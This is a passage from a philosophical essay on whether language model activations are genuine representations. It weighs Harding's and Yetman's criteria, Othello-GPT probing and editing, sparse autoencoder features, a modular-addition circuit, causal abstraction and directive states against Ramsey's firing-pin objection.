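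Harding specifies a task because she wants a test that researchers can use before philosophers settle whether a language model's states mean anything apart from human interpretation. She could add that researchers can test the same activations on many tasks. Yetman ends up close to her position. BERT sometimes judges that one sentence follows from another merely because they share the same words, which works on some test sets and fails badly on others. Yetman concludes that whether such behaviour counts as robust depends on the task and the environment, so the third condition is also relative to a task.

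Yetman argues that a system can fail with an accurate representation or succeed with an inaccurate one. A driver who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will get lost every time, while a driver who stays on the highways will do fine with a map that gets everything but the highways wrong. Since representation and misrepresentation do not explain success and failure by themselves, Yetman sees no need to include misrepresentation among the conditions.

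This argument does not count heavily against Harding. She describes misrepresentation as one source of failure among others, and says that it usually, but not always, makes performance worse. Her criterion requires only that error be possible, and both of Yetman's maps can be wrong. The possibility of error is also central to the ordinary notion of representation that Ramsey wanted to preserve.

### A network that learned Othello

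Yetman's main evidence comes from the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. To know whether a move is legal, a player has to know who currently holds the squares along a line, and a disc can change colour many times.

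Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as C5 or E6, and the network learned to predict the next square. The training data did not include the rules, the board or any information about which squares were next to each other. On new games, the model's top prediction was a legal move 99.99% of the time.

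The network might have done this with a look-up table, a stored list that pairs each input with an output. Some critics describe language models in roughly this way. Yetman notes that such a table can return only what someone has put into it. For example, a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 does not include 13 × 12.

To test this, Li and colleagues trained another copy of the network on 20 million games, none of which opened with C5, one of Othello's four possible first moves. The network still made legal moves 99.98% of the time on the ordinary test games. About a quarter of those games open with C5, so even if all the errors fell among them, the network would have made legal moves about 99.92% of the time in games with that opening.

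This rules out a table of memorised games. Some of the board positions may still have come up in the training games, because different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. But the network never saw the positions themselves, so it would have had to work out a position from the moves before it could look it up.

The result does not exclude a looser kind of table, which groups inputs by similarity and gives each group its own output. Yetman replies that the groups would be learned representations of features of the input. By Ramsey's standards, however, sorting inputs by a feature is not enough to represent that feature. A coin sorter puts each coin in the right tube, including coins it has never handled, but its slots are only receptors for size.

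Yetman agrees that behaviour alone cannot show whether a system uses a representation, so we have to look at how the system produced the behaviour. Someone who collects the children from school by an unfamiliar route might have used a map, or might have turned right at every corner and happened to arrive.

### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates above 20% at every layer. Slightly larger, non-linear probes reduced the error to 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% on the activations of an untrained network.

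Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why the linear probes had failed. The network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than its colour. When they changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes were right more than 99% of the time. The first probes had therefore found the right information under the wrong description, so a probe's success does not show that its labels are the best account of what a state is about.

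Li and colleagues then adjusted the activations, from a middle layer onwards, until the probe's output changed for a single square, such as from a white disc at E6 to a black one. If the network uses this information, it should then predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board. They counted each legal move the network left out and each illegal move it included as an error. Across 1,000 cases, the network averaged 0.12 errors with the edit, compared with 2.68 when its predictions without the edit were scored against the altered board.

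"Emergent World Representations" also reports the experiment on 1,000 Othello positions that no legal game could reach, so the model could not have memorized the correct moves from past games. Its predictions of legal moves averaged 0.06 errors with the edit, against 2.59 without it.

These are good results by Harding's standards. The output changed in a very specific way, and because a move's legality depends on several squares, the low error counts suggest that the edit left the rest of the board largely intact. The edit also created something close to a misrepresentation, because the network predicted moves that fit the altered board rather than the real game. Harding's own test would instead start with a game in which the network predicts an illegal move. A researcher would check whether the network's record of the board is wrong and, if so, whether correcting the record corrects the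 move.

The board record also resembles Ramsey's input-output representations, such as the product that a multiplication program passes to its adder. In Othello-GPT, the earlier layers seem to work out the board state, and the later layers use it to find legal moves.

Nanda and colleagues later found that from about the middle of a game, the network sometimes computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, and that this happens more often towards the end. As the board fills up, an empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so the network may be using a shortcut that does not need the whole board. But editing the board still changed its predictions late in the game, which suggests that it uses the board and the shortcut together.

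The board record itself seems to depend partly on rules of thumb. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron, or single unit, that earlier researchers had found. It responds when a player has just moved to A4 and B4 and C4 hold discs, and it shifts the record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule does not depend on who holds D4, so it must sometimes be wrong, and other parts of the network have to compensate.

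Singh and colleagues looked for more such rules. In one of the later layers, simple rules about the board described 913 of the 2,048 neurons well. Different patterns of discs can make the same move legal, and they then switched off the neurons that respond to one of these patterns. For squares away from the centre, the probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases where that pattern made the move legal, but in only 8% of cases where a different pattern did. The effect was specific to the pattern but far from complete, so the network must have other ways of finding the move.

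These findings do not show that the network lacks a representation of the board. A map drawn using rules of thumb is still a map if people navigate by it. But the findings count against the view that the network works out the whole board and then applies the rules of Othello to it. Some of its predictions may not use the board record at all.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and found that all of them learned similar features of the board. But Othello is an unusually easy case, because researchers know the correct state of every square after every move. They have no comparable record of correct answers for most of what a language model reads, or for the undiscovered chemistry that Duede's researchers hoped to find.

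### The firing pin again

Neither Harding nor Yetman tries out their criteria on Ramsey's firing pin, which good criteria should be able to exclude.

Suppose someone pulls the trigger in half of all trials, and the pin's movement matches the trigger 99% of the time, with errors equally likely in either direction. The pin then carries about 0.92 bits of information about the trigger, far more than the dog unit carried about dogs.

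Next, we remove the information by rigging the pin to move forward with the same middling force whether or not anyone pulls the trigger. A probe that reads the pin then does no better than chance at detecting a trigger pull, and the gun sometimes fires and sometimes doesn't. This is the expected kind of failure, as it was for the model that could no longer choose between "is" and "are".

The pin can even pass Harding's test for misrepresentation. If someone drops the gun, the jolt may throw the pin forward and fire a shot. If we had held the pin back, its proper position when nobody has pulled the trigger, the gun would have behaved correctly. By Harding's measure, the pin therefore misrepresented the trigger, though it would be more natural to say that the gun went off by accident.

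Harding can reply that she does not claim her criteria are sufficient. She is also concerned with complex linguistic tasks, which she thinks have no clear explanation without representation. A gun's firing can be clearly explained without it. But her assumption rules out the firing pin before the tests are applied, and the tests do not check that assumption. For an unfamiliar activation in a large network, we need to find out whether a simpler causal explanation is enough.

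The firing pin is a bigger problem for Yetman, whose four conditions are meant to be sufficient for representation and to apply to any organised physical system. The pin seems to meet all four. It carries information about the trigger, and it is part of the mechanism. The gun's firing depends on the pin, which lets the gun respond reliably to the trigger in hot and cold weather and at any angle.

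Yetman could reply that the gun does not exploit the pin's information in a "content-relevant way", a phrase from the explanation of exploitability. But applying that phrase requires already knowing how using a state as a stand-in differs from merely being pushed by it, which is what Ramsey asked for. A better reply would strengthen the condition on behaviour. Yetman borrows an example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder from many starting points and past many obstacles. Each trip has a different physical explanation, and we see what the trips have in common only by saying that the squirrel represents the feeder and the space around it. The gun always fires in the same way, so its physical explanation leaves nothing out. The stronger condition would therefore exclude the pin, but it goes beyond Yetman's definition of robustness, which requires only insensitivity to small changes.

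Neither set of criteria separates the pin from a representation, because a system can also depend on a relay that carries information. Both sets do exclude activations that correlate with a property but have no effect on the task, and Harding's also guards against edits that do general damage.

The Othello experiments showed more than the criteria require. Changing the model's record of one square makes some moves legal and others illegal, depending on the rest of the board. Combining states is not enough to make something a representation, since a gun with a safety catch also combines two. But the safety catch can only allow or prevent a shot, whereas the edits to Othello-GPT produced thousands of different changes, which are easiest to predict by working out what would be legal on the altered board. If the dog unit only raises the score for "dog", it has no such evidence in its favour,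 and it could still be a relay even if it passed every test that Harding and Yetman propose.

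## What interpretability shows about features, 2024 to 2026

Outside games like Othello, researchers often search a network's activations for features first, then try to work out what each feature is about.

Interpretability papers use the word "feature" both for parts of a network and for properties of its input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a feature as "a geometric structure in the model's activation space", which is part of the network. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) also uses the word for parts of a network, but it describes a model in training as "attending to certain features of the input", which are properties of the text or picture.

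The philosopher Iwan Williams argued in 2024 that this confusion comes from failing to distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) adds that it hides two separate research questions. The first is what a model represents (the content), such as whether it represents facts about its user. The second is which part of the model does the representing (the vehicle), such as a single neuron or a pattern across many.

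"Representation" is ambiguous in a similar way. In machine learning, it often means any pattern of activation between input and output, whatever the pattern does. In the functional sense, it means a part of the system whose job is to carry information about something outside the system and so help the system behave appropriately. Williams and colleagues presume that researchers mean it in the functional sense, reasoning that people chose the word because they assumed the patterns do this job.

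If that is right, researchers need to provide the kind of evidence Ramsey asked for. But the survey's definition of a feature requires only that its activation predict the presence of a concept and affect the model's behaviour in relation to that concept, and a gun's firing pin would pass a similar test.

### Finding features and labelling them

Single neurons are hard to label because many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. A layer can hold more features than it has neurons if each feature has its own direction, meaning a particular mix of activations across many neurons, and the directions overlap slightly. The overlap causes little interference as long as only a few features are active at once.

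A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It takes the list of activations h from one layer of the language model, turns it into a much longer list z, and then rebuilds the original list from z. Call the rebuilt list ĥ. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing h, and the second penalises activity in z, with a weight set by λ. The autoencoder therefore learns to reconstruct each input from only a few active entries in z. Researchers treat each entry as a feature, which has a corresponding direction in the language model's activations.

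The entries come without names, so researchers usually name one by collecting the inputs that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. Beckmann and Queloz describe how researchers at Anthropic found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. One feature responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes, so the researchers took it to be about transit infrastructure.

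A feature gets the label "Arabic text" because Arabic text reliably activates it, which is Ramsey's receptor notion in practice. We cannot tell from the label whether the feature depends on Arabic grammar or only on the letters, in which case Persian might activate it too. We also cannot tell how the model uses the feature, for example whether it helps choose the language of a reply.

The examples that activate a feature most strongly can even suggest the wrong job for it. Suppose a feature is most active on plural animal names and weakly active on all other plural nouns. A researcher who looked only at the top examples might label it "animals". But weak activity might be enough for the part of the network that chooses between "is" and "are", and there the feature would mark a noun as plural. A feature's meaning depends on how the network uses it, and that use may vary from task to task.

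Some of a model's knowledge may be tacit, with no corresponding feature. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the idea of tacit representation. A system cannot look up every rule it follows, because it would also need a rule for applying each one it looked up. Othello-GPT has activations that record which player holds each square, but it could follow the rule that a new disc must trap an opposing one without any activation representing that rule.

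A catalogue of features would omit this knowledge, whether or not Ramsey is right that such dispositions aren't representations. If a researcher searched a model for a feature labelled "deception" and found none, the model could still be disposed to deceive.

### Do sparse autoencoders find the model's own features?

Barez and colleagues describe several ways the features can mislead. A feature that seems to respond to every word beginning with S may not activate on "short", because a separate feature for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. A larger autoencoder may split one feature into several. For example, a feature that responds to "bank" in any sense may become one for investment banks and another for river banks. Two autoencoders that start from different random numbers and train on the same data often share fewer than half of their features.

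Williams and colleagues argue that feature splitting is a problem only for those who expect a network to have one true set of parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which are the real components of an animal, and different purposes require different levels of detail.

This is a fair answer to feature splitting, but it does not explain why two autoencoders of the same size disagree about the same model. For claims about representation, the model's processing also limits the choice of how to divide features. If later layers treat the two kinds of bank differently, the finer division marks a distinction that the model uses. If swapping one feature for the other never changes anything downstream, the division exists only in the autoencoder.

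### A circuit that adds

We can say more about a feature when researchers have traced what the network does with it next. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a small network in which researchers traced a whole circuit, a group of components that together carry out one computation. Neel Nanda and other researchers trained this network to add numbers modulo 113, which means the count returns to 0 after 112. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, which is 13 more than 113, so the answer is 13.

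The network first memorised its training examples. After about 10,000 passes through them, it also began to get nearly all the other sums right. The researchers found that it had learned to add by rotating points around a circle:

1. It turns each number a into a point at the angle θₐ = 2πka/113, where k is a whole number that sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are. It stores the point's coordinates, cos θₐ and sin θₐ.
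2. It combines the points for a and b using the formulas cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b and sin(θₐ + θ_b) = sin θₐ cos θ_b + cos θₐ sin θ_b.
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c), which is highest for the correct answer.

One circle barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones. For 55 + 71 modulo 113, the correct answer is 13. If k is 1, 13 scores 1, but 14 scores 0.998. If k is 20, 13 still scores 1 and 14 scores only 0.44, but 30 scores 0.998. Adding the scores from these two circles gives 13 a total of 2, compared with about 1.44 for 14 and 1.58 for 30. The network combined five circles in this way.

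The network uses the points as stand-ins for numbers in further processing. The circuit combines the points, and rotating by one angle and then another matches adding one number and then another. The circuit gets the right answer because of this match, as the delivery robot did when it added the distances in its table. Turning numbers into points would, by itself, be evidence only of receptors, because each number reliably produces its own point just as each temperature produces its own bend in a thermostat's strip.

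The coordinates of the combined point also stand for the sum. The final score for 13 only makes the network more likely to answer "13", so the evidence supports calling that score no more than a causal relay.

The researchers also switched off the circuit to see how well the network did from memory, and switched off everything else to see how well the circuit did alone. Repeating this during training let them follow the circuit as it formed and the memorised examples as they faded. These experiments show that the circuit produces the network's answers, but a gun also needs its firing pin to fire, and the pin doesn't represent anything. The case for representation depends on how the circuit uses the points. A more direct test would move the point for 55 to the position for 56 on every circle and check that the answer goes up by one, whatever the other number is.

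Totals start again from 0 when they reach 113 because a full turn of a circle returns to its starting point, so no activation in the circuit has to stand for that rule. In Dennett's terms, the network represents the rule tacitly, in its weights, while its activations represent the numbers.

### Decoding, control and representation

Researchers usually know much less about features in large models. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort the evidence for such features using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal claims. The lowest rung has claims that two things occur together. The middle rung has claims that changing one thing changes another. The top rung has claims about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

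If a probe can predict from a model's activations whether it will refuse a request, that is the weakest kind of evidence, a correlation. Some earlier state might cause both the activations and the refusal, so changing the activations might not affect the refusal. Researchers can test this by steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. They have found directions that a probe reads accurately but that do not reliably change behaviour when used for steering.

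Successful steering does not show that a direction represents a concept. If adding a direction to a model's activations makes it refuse requests, researchers have found a way to control refusal. But the direction may mix several concepts, or it may work through a mechanism that the model does not normally use.

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues used language models to classify 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. In 53.5% of cases, readers could take the wording to claim more than the method supported. The gap was two rungs in 12.4% of cases, for example when a paper used only a probe but concluded that a model "encodes" something. The team warns against treating these figures as evidence that the findings are unreliable, because many researchers use "encodes" loosely to mean that a probe can read the information.

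The study's scheme places the word "represents" on the top rung, but even evidence from that rung would not answer Ramsey's question. A gun's firing pin represents nothing, even though we can say of a particular shot that the gun would not have fired if the pin had stayed still.

### When the mapping does the work

Causal abstraction is a more ambitious approach in which researchers try to match a network to a whole algorithm. They propose an algorithm and look for a mapping between its variables and the network's activations. They then check whether changing the activations mapped to a variable changes the network's output as changing that variable would in the algorithm.

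Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, tried this with sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". In their algorithm, a variable records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and the answer is the other person. To test it, they used the mapping to replace the variable's value with the one from a sentence in which the first person named is the giver. If the network follows the algorithm, it should then answer "Kristi".

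They prove that this kind of test is empty if the mapping can be as complicated as we like. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- For each possible output, every layer has some pattern of activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
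- The network performs the task correctly.

These assumptions cause trouble because a complicated enough mapping can identify the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would do, and put in activations that produce that answer. The mapping then does the task itself, so we learn almost nothing about the network from the match.

In the experiments, a non-linear mapping could match a network to the algorithm even when the network did not perform the task. With such a mapping, language models with random weights matched the algorithm in 100% of tests on the sentences about giving. A small network with random weights matched in over 80% of tests on a task about whether pairs of inputs are equal. Linear mappings came close to a perfect match on the sentences only with a fully trained model.

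The theorem shows only that a suitable mapping exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. But the mappings' scores in the experiments come from examples held out of training.

Harding worried that a large probe could do the recognising itself, and Sutter and colleagues show that interventions do not remove this worry. Allowing only linear mappings helps, and there is some reason to do so, because a unit in the next layer starts by adding up weighted activations and can easily pick up information that lies along a direction. But networks may also store information in non-linear ways, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping should be.

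### The Golden Gate Bridge

Beckmann and Queloz are more optimistic. They argue that features give language models something like concepts, although they think the resulting understanding is very different from ours. Their main example is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge. Pictures of the bridge activate it, as do descriptions in different languages. It activates most strongly only when the bridge is present, which counts against labels such as "bridge" or "famous landmark". When researchers turned the feature up, the model kept returning to the bridge, even naming it when a user asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

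These tests rule out many other labels, and a mapping that uses a single direction is too simple to produce the match by itself. But a feature that only relays a signal could also respond reliably and have causal effects. A stronger argument comes from how the model may use the feature afterwards. Beckmann and Queloz suggest that later processing uses it to recall that the bridge is in San Francisco, opened in 1937 and was the work of Joseph Strauss. Their description is deliberately simplified, but they cite intervention studies that locate much of this kind of recall in particular layers.

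A researcher could test this by replacing the Golden Gate direction with one for the Brooklyn Bridge and asking about the bridge's location, opening date and designer. If the answers changed to New York, 1883 and John Roebling, the direction would be standing in for a bridge in several kinds of processing. The model would be using the direction to find a different fact for each question. A sceptic might compare the direction to a switch that turns on several lamps, but such a switch turns on the same lamps every time.

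### States that direct behaviour

Ward's answer to the job description challenge centers on this kind of flexibility. It covers directive states, which shape what a system does, whereas most of Ramsey's examples, such as maps, concern how the world is.

The directive counterpart of a receptor is a trigger, a state that reliably causes one particular behaviour. A nerve cell in the spine that makes a muscle contract is a trigger, because it can cause the contraction in only one way. But activity in the premotor cortex, which helps plan movement, can make an animal grasp an object with different fingers or from different starting positions, depending on the object. Saying that this activity represents grasping helps explain how the animal succeeds when conditions change.

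Ward concludes that a directive state is a representation if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome and could do so through different behaviours. "Specific" means roughly that small changes in the state lead to small changes in the outcome. The cerebellar states that keep us balanced help us throw a ball, but they do not represent throwing, because they contribute to nearly everything we do.

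Ward does not discuss steering, but we can extend the account to it. Suppose that adding a direction makes a model refuse requests. If the model always gives the same stock apology, the direction is only a trigger. But the model might refuse a French request in French, or leave one dangerous step out of an otherwise helpful answer. If researchers blocked its usual opening words, it might refuse in another way. The direction would then produce the same outcome through different behaviours, which would make it a good candidate for a directive representation. To meet the specificity condition, adding less of the direction should also make the refusals milder or less frequent.

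Steering alone could not settle this, because the experimenter supplies the activation and may make it stronger than it ever is in normal use. Researchers would also have to show that the model activates the direction on its own when it refuses, and that removing the direction prevents all these kinds of refusal.

They would also have to decide what counts as a different behaviour. If every change of wording counts, almost any direction will pass. Ward recognises this problem. Someone could say that a heart pumps blood through one behaviour when it beats 80 times a minute and another when it beats 90. One possible reply is to let the purpose of the explanation decide, but then whether something is a representation would depend on that purpose. Another is to count two behaviours as different only if the part of the system that uses the state treats them differently. For a language model, that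 would mean studying the layers that read the direction to see whether they process a refusal in French differently from one in English.
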